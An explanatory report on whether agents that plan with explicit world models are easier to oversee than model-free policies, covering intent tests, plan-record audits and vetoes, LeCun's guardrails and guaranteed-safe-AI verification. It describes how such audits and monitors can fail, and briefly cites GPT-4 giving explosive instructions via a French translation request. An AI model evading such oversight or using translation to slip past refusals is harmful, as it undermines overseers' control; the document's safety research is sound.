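# Whether explicit world models make AI agents more transparent than model-free policies

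## How planning agents and model-free policies choose actions

An AI agent is a system that receives observations from an environment and responds with actions, such as a robot controller, a game player, or a program that operates a web browser. Some agents have a world model, a component that predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and a proposed action, and they choose actions by comparing the predicted outcomes. Others use a model-free policy, a learned mapping from observations to actions with no separate component that predicts consequences. Control engineers have built agents that use predictive models for decades. Interest in them has grown again in recent years, partly because of Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal for autonomous machine intelligence, which puts a world model at the centre of the agent.

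Supporters of the predictive design often add that it makes an agent more transparent, because people can inspect the outcomes it predicts and the scores it gives them to learn what it is trying to bring about. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on describing agency in AI systems, remarks that many recent world models are "explainable" because of their transparent architecture. The claim matters for safety, since an overseer who can read an agent's intentions might be able to stop it before it acts.

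### Policies, value functions and world models

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sorts the field's methods by what the agent learns, usually a policy, a value function, a model, or some combination of these.

A policy outputs an action, or a probability for each available action. The probability of action a in situation s is written π(a | s). *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives a fuller version, in which the policy's input is a task and the whole history of observations and actions. A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as an input and is meant to pursue whichever goal it is given.

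A value function predicts total future reward. V(s) is the total an agent can expect from situation s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a first and then acts as usual. An agent that has learned Q does not need a separate policy, because it can take whichever action has the highest Q. Such agents count as model-free because Q predicts only the total reward, not the events that produce it.

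A world model outputs a predicted state. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) writes the model as a probability distribution over the next state, the next observation and the reward, given the present state and an action. It also notes that the term now covers many sorts of general-purpose simulators outside reinforcement learning. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) notes that some researchers use the term for a module that designers install and train for the purpose, while others use it for a representation of the world that they discover inside a network nobody designed to have one. The dispute over transparency concerns the installed module.

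A learned model usually compresses its observations into a latent state, a vector of numbers with no assigned meanings, rather than a list of facts such as "vase: intact". It then predicts the next vector from that state. Zhu cautions that a latent state need not match the real state of the environment one to one. In Zhu's extreme example, the network turns every history into the same vector, so the next vector is perfectly predictable but contains no information. To find out what a latent state contains, people use a decoder, a network that turns it back into an image or another readable form, or a probe, a small classifier or regressor trained to read one chosen fact from a network's internal activations.

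### Planning at the moment of acting

Having a world model does not settle how an agent uses it. In decision-time planning, the agent chooses an action by searching, at the moment of acting, over action sequences whose outcomes the world model predicts. A common version is model predictive control. The planner proposes a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, and the world model rolls the state forward through s₁, s₂ and the rest. The planner then looks for the sequence with the highest expected value of

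R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + V(s_end)

where R is the reward at each step and V is an estimate of everything that comes after the last simulated state. When V is a learned network, it is called a critic. There are usually too many sequences to try them all. Random shooting, the simplest remedy, draws sequences at random and keeps the best. The cross-entropy method draws a batch, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the best few, draws again from that distribution, and repeats. The agent then executes only the first action of the winning sequence, observes the result and plans afresh, so most of any given plan is provisional. Other planners search a tree of possible futures instead; *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists MuZero, which does this, among the notable decision-time planners.

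An agent can also use its world model only in training. The model generates imagined experience, a policy learns from it, and the trained policy then acts without using the model. This process is usually called background planning, and it produces an imagination-trained policy, as in the Dreamer agents. Murphy describes it as amortising the planning into a reactive policy, because the computation is done in advance so that the agent can act quickly. When it acts, an imagination-trained policy looks the same from outside as a model-free policy, since both take in an observation and output an action.

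Alver and Precup (2022) distinguish two kinds of planning in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Decision-time planning computes a single action for the current state. Background planning improves a stored estimate of value across many states, and the agent just looks up the answer when it needs to act. So only the decision-time planner produces a plan for each action. An engineer could run an imagination-trained agent's world model alongside it and print the forecasts, but those forecasts would have played no part in the choice.

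A decision-time planner does not keep a record of its planning by default. Alver and Precup note that such agents usually discard their local value estimates once they have picked an action. Engineers can save a plan record of the candidate action sequences, predicted states and scores for each decision, but it can be large. A planner that samples 500 candidates of ten steps each generates 5,000 predicted states before it takes a single action.

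Some recent systems fit neither design neatly. Zhu describes "world-action models", which learn to predict future observations and produce actions in one training process. One of them, Fast-WAM, can act without predicting future frames, and performs competitively with systems that generate both frames and actions. Language models trained on interaction logs also learn both skills from one objective, since the next item in a log is sometimes an action and sometimes the environment's response. For any such hybrid, the important question is whether the agent predicted and compared the outcomes of several proposed actions before it acted.

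### The robot and the vase

Suppose a robot has to cross a room to its charging dock. The route to the right takes 6 steps but breaks a vase, while the route to the left takes 10 steps and avoids it. The designers have specified a penalty (a negative reward) of 1 per step plus 5 for a broken vase, and the robot should keep the total low. This rule is the written objective, the part of the scoring rule that people specified, not any part the system learned. A decision-time planner runs both routes through its world model and can log the following.

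| Candidate | Predicted outcome | Cost of steps | Cost of breakage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | At the dock, vase broken | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Long route | At the dock, vase intact | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The agent chooses the long route by a margin of one. Anyone who reads the log can see that the world model predicted a breakage on the short route and that this prediction changed the agent's choice.

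In the same room, a model-free policy trained on the same costs outputs a probability for "left" that depends on how it turns values into choices. Under the Boltzmann rule that Murphy describes, each action gets a weight equal to the exponential of its value divided by a "temperature". With the temperature set to 1, total costs of 10 and 11 give a probability of 0.73 for left and 0.27 for right. A greedy policy would give 1 and 0. Neither output represents the vase. A robot with no vase penalty would produce the same 0.73 in a room where the route on the right took 11 steps. A Q function is only slightly more informative. It outputs −10 and −11, but the −11 could mean six steps and a broken vase or eleven steps and no breakage.

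### When an outcome counts as intended

The plan record contains everything the model predicted, and much of it will have had no bearing on the choice. For example, the record may include a prediction that the robot will wake a sleeping dog if it takes the long route, but that prediction alone doesn't show whether the robot meant to wake the dog.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says that an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good, had it been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. The paper's example is a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. He would not want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the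 car was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

The same test works on the robot. Suppose the vase were safe whatever the robot did. The short route would then cost 6 and the long one 10, and the robot would switch, so sparing the vase was a reason for going the long way. Suppose instead that the dog were going to wake up whatever the robot did. The totals would stay at 11 and 10 and the robot would still go left. Waking the dog was a side effect. An intended outcome, then, is a predicted outcome that made a difference to the choice: had it been settled regardless, the agent would have acted otherwise. (Ward and colleagues ask only that the alternative become as good, which differs from this when there is a tie.)

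If the vase penalty is lowered to 3, the short route totals 9 and the long route 10, so the robot takes the short route and breaks the vase. Under the definition, it did not intend to break the vase, because guaranteeing a broken vase on the long route too would raise that route's total to 13 and give the robot no reason to switch. It did intend to arrive quickly, because it would have chosen the long route if that route had taken only 6 steps, for a total of 6. An overseer still has good reason to care about the vase. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition captures what lawyers call direct intent, and that a broader legal notion, indirect intent, also includes almost certain side effects. A plan record is useful for assessing both kinds of intent, because it can list a predicted side effect whether or not the effect influenced the choice.

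An agent may also have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Suppose the robot takes a long route with a penalty of 10 because the short route would break a vase and a lamp. Each breakage adds 5 to the short route's penalty, for a total of 16. If the vase were guaranteed to survive, the short route's penalty would fall to 11, which is still worse than 10. If both objects were guaranteed to survive, it would fall to 6. Ward and colleagues therefore consider outcomes jointly and look for a smallest set that would make the alternative at least as good. That set contains the vase and the lamp but not the dog, so the robot intended to spare both objects.

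On this account, intention also depends on the available alternatives. Both routes end at the dock, so if they are the only options, the robot cannot intend to reach the dock by picking one of them. If it can also stand still, but being uncharged carries a large penalty, then it does intend to reach the dock when it picks a route.

The formal version compares the expected utility of the agent's chosen policy with that of an alternative policy in an altered causal model that holds the outcomes in question at the values they would have had under the chosen policy. The agent intended those outcomes if the alternative's utility is at least as large as the chosen policy's and no smaller set of outcomes would meet this condition. In the vase example, the chosen policy's utility is −10 and the alternative's is −6. The causal model represents the agent's own beliefs, so a robot whose world model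 wrongly predicts that the long route spares the vase still intends to spare it. For a decision-time planner, the world model can stand in for those beliefs, and an intention can be checked by changing one term in the log and comparing the totals again.

That option is missing for a system whose beliefs nobody can inspect. For such systems, Ward and colleagues give a behavioural test, which changes the environment so that the outcome is guaranteed and checks whether the agent acts differently. They prove that this test agrees with the belief-based definition if the agent is optimal under every such change and departs from its default only for a strictly higher utility. One of their cases is a reinforcement learning agent in the video game CoinRun, trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers placed the coin in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of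 the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there.

The test can mislead when the change affects more than the outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A naive reading of the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have revealed what the text was about, or changed how GPT-4 weighed helpfulness against harmlessness.

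### What "transparent" has to mean

The claim that world models make agents "transparent" is too vague to test unless "transparent" is defined. It becomes testable if the word means that an overseer can learn an agent's intended outcomes from its plan record. This version of the claim requires three conditions to hold, as well as a comparison.

People must be able to read the predictions, but where the table above says "vase broken", a real planner may have only a latent state. Under a reasonable standard from Li and colleagues, a simple function, often a linear one, should map the network's internal state to something a person can describe. An arbitrarily complicated function might compute the description itself, so its success would be little evidence about what the network represents. They also require that no equally simple function of the raw input gives the same result.

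The plan and the written objective explain an action only if they determine it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. If a log shows plans and predicted consequences that don't influence the action, it is readable but doesn't explain what the agent did. Learned parts of the score can also outweigh the written part. For example, on the written objective, where lower is better, the long route scores 10 and the route that breaks the vase scores 11. If a critic adds 3 to the long route for reasons nobody specified, its total rises to 13 and the robot breaks the vase.

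The predictions must also hold when the agent carries out the plan. Suppose the long route crosses a loose rug and the robot topples the vase after all. The record correctly showed what the robot intended but not what would happen. Because planners revise their plans at every step, a fair test compares predictions with outcomes only for the actions the agent took. Zhu makes the related point that small errors in situations an agent visits can matter more than large ones elsewhere.

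A probe that can read the current state from a world model is not evidence that the model accurately predicts the effects of actions. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) describes a model of a simulated cheetah whose latent state captured the current value of the quantity relevant to the task, but which badly distorted how actions would change that quantity. The predicted change as a whole was close to the real one in direction, but the component that mattered for the task was too large and pointed nearly at right angles to the true one. A second model did not show the same severe combination of errors, so the problem is not universal.

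The final requirement is that a policy of equal ability must reveal less. "Equal ability" rules out comparing a planner on an easy problem with a policy on a hard one. Even at equal ability, though, a policy may not reveal less. Bush and colleagues studied a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Using linear probes on its activations, they could predict which squares it would push boxes off and in which direction, and altering those representations steered its behaviour. Agents of this type outperform MuZero at the game, so this is not a weak policy. A fair comparison has to set the plan record against everything that probes and behavioural tests can extract from a policy, not just its action probabilities.

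## The case that a separate world model makes intentions visible

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, is the best-known advocate of agents that plan with a separate world model. On safety, he argues mainly that people could control such agents. Other researchers have argued that people could also see what the agents intend. People can control an agent without knowing its intentions, just as a speed limiter keeps a lorry below 90 km/h without revealing where the driver is going.

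### LeCun's objective-driven architecture

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes an agent made of separate modules. The work is a position paper, not a report on a working system, and LeCun describes almost all of its ideas as old ones in a new arrangement. The main modules are these:

- The perception module turns sensor signals into an estimate of the current state of the world.
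- The world model can predict several futures for the same sequence of actions, because the world is not fully predictable.
- The intrinsic cost is a number for how bad a state is. Designers fix the rule that computes it, and learning cannot alter that rule.
- The critic estimates the intrinsic cost still to come.
- The actor proposes action sequences and searches for one with a low total cost.
- The configurator prepares the other modules for the task at hand, partly by changing how much each cost term counts.

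The cost of a state s is a weighted sum of intrinsic terms (IC) and critic terms (TC):

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + u_k IC_k(s) + v₁TC₁(s) + … + v_l TC_l(s)

The configurator sets the weights u and v. In the vase example, IC₁ could be 1 for every step and IC₂ could be 1 at the moment a vase breaks. With weights of 1 and 5 and no critic, the two routes have costs of 11 and 10, as before.

LeCun's examples of terms in the intrinsic cost include excessive force on a robot's body, dangerous heat, a low battery, and social drives such as finding people's pain unpleasant. An earlier preview, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), also lists violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. He wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent's behaviour cannot drift. Choosing the right drives is a hard problem, as the safety researcher Steven Byrnes has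 argued. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, say that the design differs from reinforcement learning because the cost function is known, so the agent can predict a cost without acting first. That is true of the intrinsic cost, but the critic has to be learned.

LeCun's agent can act in two ways. In Mode-2, it plans by model predictive control, the loop described in the previous section. In Mode-1, a policy module maps the state directly to an action without using the world model or the cost module. Planning takes a lot of computation, and the agent's single world model can serve only one task at a time, so LeCun proposes training the policy module to copy the actions that planning selects. A skill that at first required planning would then become a reflex. Any argument that plans reveal intentions applies only to Mode-2, so it would cover less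 of the agent's behaviour as the agent gained experience.

The architecture does include a partial record of plans. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and can include states imagined during planning. LeCun included the memory to supply training data for the critic, but an overseer could read it too.

### "By design, not by fine-tuning"

LeCun discusses safety only briefly in the 2022 paper. He mentions "safety guardrails" once, when advising that the configurator adjust the intrinsic cost only in simple ways, since complex adjustments could make the agent's drives hard to control. He also calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals.

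Guardrails became much more prominent in LeCun's later talks. In a 2023 talk at MIT, according to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he offered the design as an answer to the alignment problem, or how to get AI systems to do what people want. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". The agent now had a task objective, which measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which are immutable and apply to every state along the way. A robot that broke a vase in the fourth step could not make up for it by arriving at the right place in the tenth.

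In the same lecture, LeCun extended this to planning at several levels of detail. In his example, a traveller in a New York office wants to reach Paris. A high-level plan sets getting to the airport as a subgoal, and a lower-level plan covers reaching the street and finding a taxi. Guardrails apply at each level, so a dangerous taxi ride would violate them even if the overall itinerary were harmless.

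Fine-tuning means training an existing network further, usually on examples of good and bad responses. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that this is how developers make large language models safe. One of his objections, made in the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), is that developers can train a model on common questions but will always miss a long tail of others. A planner computes the guardrail cost of each candidate plan just before it acts, even in a situation nobody anticipated. This is an advantage if the world model and the cost terms are still accurate in that situation.

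His Harvard slides also contain a more mathematical objection. Suppose each token (a word or piece of a word) has probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is about 0.37 when e is 1% and n is 100. But the formula assumes errors are independent and permanent, so it doesn't describe a system that notices and corrects its mistakes.

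LeCun left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs, with a reported $1 billion in seed funding (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). AMI Labs lists "controllable and safe" as one of four properties it wants its systems to have. In his slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun contrasts agents that search for actions using a world model with agents that map states to actions. He puts agents based on language models in the second group. He told the audience that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

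He made a similar case in Seoul that October. According to *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, he said that recent security incidents involving AI agents had exposed weak safeguards, and that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risks. He is not arguing from a fear of hostile machines. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) draws on an interview from the same month about his view of such incidents.

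In all these statements, LeCun claims that designers can constrain what the agent does. He does not claim that an overseer can read its plans, and some of his advice makes reading them harder. In the Brown slides, he recommends that world models predict in an abstract representation space and says they should not be simulators, digital twins or video generators. Such a model produces no picture of the future unless engineers add a decoder. In the interview with Manyika, he says that predictive models in science are "not necessarily models that explain anything".

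His design does imply a limited form of inspection. A guardrail against broken vases has to compute, from a predicted latent state, a number that goes up when a vase breaks. An overseer could read that number without understanding the rest of the state. This would work only for hazards that the designers had thought of, and only if the number really tracked the hazard.

The guardrails might also fail to constrain the agent even when they detect the hazard. LeCun's slides describe them both as costs and as a way to implement constraints. If they work only as costs, other costs can outweigh them, as happened when the vase penalty fell to 3 and the robot took the short route. A constraint would rule out that route regardless of the other costs.

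### Vendrov's argument for visible intentions

In a discussion of the 2022 paper soon after it appeared, Ivan Vendrov argued that LeCun's agent would be easier to interpret than one trained by model-free reinforcement learning, because it plans explicitly. The agent takes each planned action because it predicts that the action will lead to a particular low-cost state, which gives the action a clear causal explanation. Vendrov accepted that this state might be hard to decode, but he thought decoding it would still be much easier than working out what an agent is trying to do from the activations of a policy network.

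The comparison is plausible because it is easier to check what a latent state represents than what a policy aims at. Whether a latent state represents a broken vase is a factual question. Engineers can show the system rooms with broken and intact vases, train a probe to tell the latent states apart, and check the probe on new rooms. They can then run the world model forward, apply the probe to the predicted state, and compare the result with what happens. To train a similar probe for a policy's aims, they would need examples in which they already knew the aim. Behaviour alone often leaves that open, as with the CoinRun agent that appeared to pursue the coin but was running to the end of the level. Critics reply that a world model is itself a mass of learned numbers, and the comparison depends on how readable those numbers turn out to be.

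Vendrov's argument depends on the world model and the actor staying separate through training, which he noted LeCun assumes without defending. LeCun counts it as a strength that every module in his design is differentiable, meaning that engineers can calculate how a small change in any part would affect the final cost. The planner uses this information to improve its actions, but a training process could also use it to change the world model. If the world model learned only from its prediction errors, training would push it to represent a broken vase as broken. If it also learned from the agent's costs, training could favour predictions that led to low costs over predictions that were true. The world model might then take on some of the work of choosing actions, and its predicted states would no longer be purely forecasts.

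Dawid and LeCun suggest training the world model mainly by self-supervised learning, where a network learns to predict hidden parts of its input from visible ones. That would help keep the world model separate from the rest of the agent, although it wouldn't prove that the two had stayed separate.

Vendrov thought that simple built-in drives, combined with a world model trained only for accuracy, could produce intelligent behaviour that nobody could classify as safe or dangerous in advance. In his view, whether a deployment ended in catastrophe would depend mostly on the safeguards around the agent and less on the agent's own properties. Readable plans would therefore be useful, because they would let a supervising process stop the agent when a plan looked suspicious.

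### How an audit would work

If Vendrov is right, an overseer could audit a decision before the agent carried it out. The audit starts with a plan record detailed enough to reproduce the choice. The record should include the starting state, the candidate action sequences, the predicted states, the configurator's weights, and each cost term as a separate number. A total of 11 alone could hide the vase, just as a Q function does. The critic's contribution also needs to be recorded separately, so that the overseer can tell what people specified from what the system learned.

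The overseer then reads the predicted states of the chosen plan, using a decoder or probes if the states are latent. The overseer can't tell from these states alone why the agent chose the plan, because they may include side effects such as waking the dog.

Comparing the chosen plan with the rejected ones narrows down the explanation. The short route would have saved four steps but incurred a penalty of 5 for breaking the vase. The robot would have been indifferent between the routes at a penalty of 4, and would have broken the vase at any lower penalty. An overseer who had expected the vase to be safe in almost any circumstances would learn that it had survived by a margin of one step.

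Next, the overseer deletes or changes a cost term and lets the agent plan again. Without the vase penalty, the routes cost 6 and 10, and the robot switches to the short one. This test is closely related to the one for an intended outcome. If the vase were going to break whatever the robot did, the penalty would add 5 to both routes, giving 11 and 15. The gap would still be 4, so both tests give the same result. The results can differ if the outcome matters in more than one way. For example, if broken glass also slowed the robot down, deleting the penalty would still leave a delay in the cost of the short route only, while a guaranteed breakage would slow the robot on any route that crossed the glass.

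The overseer could make two mistakes at this step. The first is to recalculate the totals of the logged candidates without rerunning the search. A method like the cross-entropy method concentrates its samples around plans that scored well under the old costs, so the best plan under the new costs may not be in the log. The second is to delete the written penalty but leave the critic unchanged. Suppose the planner simulates only four steps and the robot would reach the vase on the fifth. No breakage appears in the simulated part of the short route, but a critic trained on past penalties may still give that route a bad score. The robot would then still go left after the written penalty was deleted, and the overseer might wrongly conclude that the vase had not affected its choice. A proper test would also have to retrain the critic without the penalty or remove the critic's contribution to the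 score.

Finally, the overseer can veto the plan before the agent acts. Because the agent replans after every action, one approval can't cover the whole route. A ten-step journey would need up to ten checks, so in practice a program would do most of them and refer doubtful plans to a person. Repeated checks can also catch harm that the first plan doesn't show. If the robot took the short route and could see only four steps ahead, its first plan would look harmless, but the plan it made after one step would include the broken vase, and the overseer could still stop it then. This would fail if the first step was already irreversible.

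An overseer could also use a separate world model to veto a model-free policy's actions. That could prevent accidents, but it wouldn't explain why the policy chose those actions. Forecasts shown alongside an imagination-trained policy have the same limitation.

### Assigning blame after a failure

The same record helps engineers work out what caused an accident. If the robot breaks the vase, any of four faults could be responsible, and each would leave a different trace.

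| Fault | What the record shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | No vase in the starting state | Compare the estimate with the camera image |
| Prediction | A vase in the starting state, and still intact in the predicted outcome | Compare each predicted next state with the observed one |
| Objective | A broken vase, with a total of 9 against 10 for the long route | Ask whether people endorse the weights |
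| Search | A broken vase, with a total of 11, and no long route among the candidates | Search again with more candidates |

Each fault needs a different repair. More training data may fix a bad prediction but won't change a vase penalty that is too low, and a higher penalty won't help a robot that hasn't seen the vase. With a model-free policy, engineers can retrain the network on the failure and see whether its behaviour improves, but its outputs alone don't show which fault they fixed.

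This advantage is smaller when the fault lies in how the modules work together. Vendrov compared the situation to self-driving cars, where engineers can understand and debug each component separately, but testing how the components interact across a wide range of environments still requires massive and continuing investment.

### Labelled models and open plans

Researchers in active inference expect transparency for a different reason. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent has a generative model, a probability model of how hidden causes produce what it observes, and acts to keep its observations close to the ones it expects or prefers. Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* that such a model is easy to audit because its factors have explicit labels. One part links hidden states to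 observations, another gives the probability of moving from one state to the next, a third lists preferred outcomes, and a fourth gives the agent's prior preference for particular courses of action. An auditor could therefore see whether the robot went left because it expected to spare the vase or out of habit.

Albarracin and colleagues go as far as to say that, at one level, committing to a generative model "dissolves the explainability problem", since people then have direct access to the agent's beliefs. Their argument depends on the labels, which LeCun's learned latent states lack. It works best where people have chosen the factors themselves, and even then the auditor must be fluent in this kind of model. (Some other proposals make human readability a requirement for the world model.)

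They also propose that the agent should monitor itself. Higher layers of the model would take the lower layers' conclusions as data, and an interface, perhaps a large language model, would turn the results into ordinary language. As a precedent, they cite a 2019 model that could report its own emotional states. But they describe language models as black boxes, so an auditor would need to check the interface's explanation against the labelled model underneath. The paper describes an architecture but does not test whether people understand its decisions better.

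In *Notes on AI for complex, consequential problems*, Eric Drexler proposes an "open agency" model that makes plans open to inspection by dividing a single agent's work into separate roles. Generative models propose a variety of plans, independent critics help people choose between them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in limited steps with budgets and deadlines. Very capable models could fill any of these roles. Because the plan has to pass from one system to another, it can't exist only in a network's activations. The systems that carry it out must be able to interpret it as a set of actions, and Drexler expects that people often could too. He considers poorly explained plans good candidates for rejection.

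This version of the argument does not need a readable world model. Drexler says that interpretability is important for proposals but less important for the processes that develop them, and he accepts that models may exchange unreadable messages while they generate plans and test them against predictions. An overseer would see "take the long route to the dock" and any accompanying explanation, but might not see the predicted broken vase that ruled out the short route. Drexler relies on the independent critics to catch plans whose stated reasons are incomplete or false, so his proposal depends on those critics not sharing the planner's errors or aims.

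## The case for world models built to be read

Drexler's proposal makes plans readable but leaves the world model as it is. Other researchers want to make the world model itself readable. They think a separate predictive module helps an overseer little if it contains only an unlabelled vector, so designers should build it from terms that people already understand. An overseer could then look up "vase broken" in the model without training a probe to find it.

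### The vase rule as a program

A readable world model for the robot and the vase could be as short as this:

```
state: robot_square, vase_intact

predict(state, action):
    next.robot_square = square that action leads to from state.robot_square
    next.vase_intact  = state.vase_intact and next.robot_square != VASE_SQUARE
    return next

rule: vase_intact is true in every predicted state
```

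A checker, a program that searches for proofs, can prove that any route in this model that avoids the vase's square leaves the vase intact. The vase starts intact, and a step that doesn't take the robot onto that square can't break it, so by induction the vase stays intact however long the route is. The checker would therefore approve the long route. For the short route, it would report that the rule fails on the fifth step, when the robot reaches the vase.

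The proof does not depend on how the robot chooses its actions. A model-free policy would also satisfy the rule if a filter blocked every action that led onto the vase's square. The rule is a constraint rather than a penalty, so saving four steps can't outweigh it.

However, the proof applies only to the model. Suppose the real room has a loose rug on the long route. An engineer could add it by inserting two lines just before the line about the vase:

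```
    if state.robot_square == RUG_SQUARE:
        next.robot_square = any adjacent square
```

The checker now has to consider every square the robot might slide to. If the vase stands next to the rug, the long route fails the check. Without those two lines, the proof would succeed even though the real robot might knock over the vase. An expert could notice the missing rug by reading the program's list of variables, which a latent state doesn't have, though people often overlook omissions even in readable code.

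### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same arrangement for AI systems in general. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. Without a world model, the verifier could check only rules about inputs and outputs, such as "never turn right when the camera shows a vase", rather than rules about what happens to the vase.

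The paper grades world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
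| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world |

An undecoded latent model of the kind LeCun recommends would be at Level 1. Human understanding first plays a role at Level 2 and is required at Level 3.

Specifications and verifiers also have scales. A Level 9 verifier gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider Level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people can trust a proof they haven't read if they trust the program that checks it, which may be only a few hundred lines long. People still have to understand the model and the specification. Even a readable specification can have unreadable parts. At Level 4 of the specification scale, the rule is written in logic but relies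 on neural networks to connect human concepts to physical states, so an overseer could read "the vase stays intact" without knowing what the network counted as a vase.

This approach does not by itself reveal an agent's intentions. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the guarantee would hold even if the AI system remained uninterpretable. The proof about the vase would be the same whether the robot went left to protect it or out of habit. But if the agent also plans with the readable model, an overseer could read the record of its plans directly and test for intended outcomes.

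The room with the vase is far simpler than most places where people would want such guarantees. One of the paper's examples is a household robot that cleans, fetches things and moves safely around people. Its world model would have to cover many home layouts and the robot's physical limits, and the paper does not include that model.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ten steps and an error rate of 1%, that is about 0.90. Second, an AI that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Third, every safety strategy relies on assumptions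 about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

The second reply is weaker than it looks, because the accurate model inside a dangerous AI might be unreadable. The paper expresses doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that was both interpretable and highly accurate. It suggests listing things a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the proof to cover all of them. That keeps the model readable but can make the rule impossible to satisfy. If a visitor might walk into the vase at any moment, no plan can guarantee that the vase stays intact, so the engineers would have to settle for the rule "the robot does not touch the vase".

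### Physical quantities and program code

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and epidemic simulations. For systems too complex for that, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that large language models could write the world model as a probabilistic program (code that includes random events), often called a code world model. (The same name can refer to a neural network that predicts what a program will do when it runs, which is no more readable than other networks.) Dalrymple and colleagues expect such programs to be interpretable by default if the language model learned from human-written code. The programs could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audited them.

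The main difficulty is accuracy. Suppose the vase sometimes breaks when the robot passes through a square next to it, because the robot's arm sticks out. The program above would be wrong, but an engineer could find the faulty line and replace the test for the vase's square with a test for distance. The correction would apply to every vase. A real home might need thousands of corrections like this, which would make the program much harder to audit than one with three lines.

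A less drastic option is to keep the neural network and give its latent state a physical meaning. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, argue that learned latent states are of limited use for planning and safety verification because they don't map directly to physical quantities. They propose four principles:

- Organise the latent space by physical function. For the robot, one group of numbers might hold positions and another the appearance of the room.
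- Make the representation respond to physical changes in the right way. If the vase moves a metre to the left, its position should change by a metre and its colour shouldn't change at all.
- Combine several kinds and strengths of supervision in training, such as exact measurements for some images and rough ranges for others.
- Divide the generated output into parts, so that the model is easier to scale and verify.

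Peper and colleagues found experimental support for each principle on two benchmarks. The approach suits quantities that people can name and at least partly measure. It is less useful for a variable such as "the visitor is annoyed", which has no agreed unit.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple also led Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The programme originally planned to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, as Nora Ammann explains in its revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*. That demonstration was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

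The plan has since changed substantially. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon gain many of the abilities the programme had meant to develop. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand and moved its £18 million into tools for writing and checking formal models. Ammann had taken over from Dalrymple by the time of an April update from ARIA (2026), and also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

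Formal methods have a good record in software. In HACMS, an American programme, formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. But software is an unusually favourable case, because a program's code already describes much of its behaviour exactly. A verified firewall would be good evidence that AI can help people produce large proofs, but much weaker evidence that anyone can write a readable model of a physical environment such as a kitchen.

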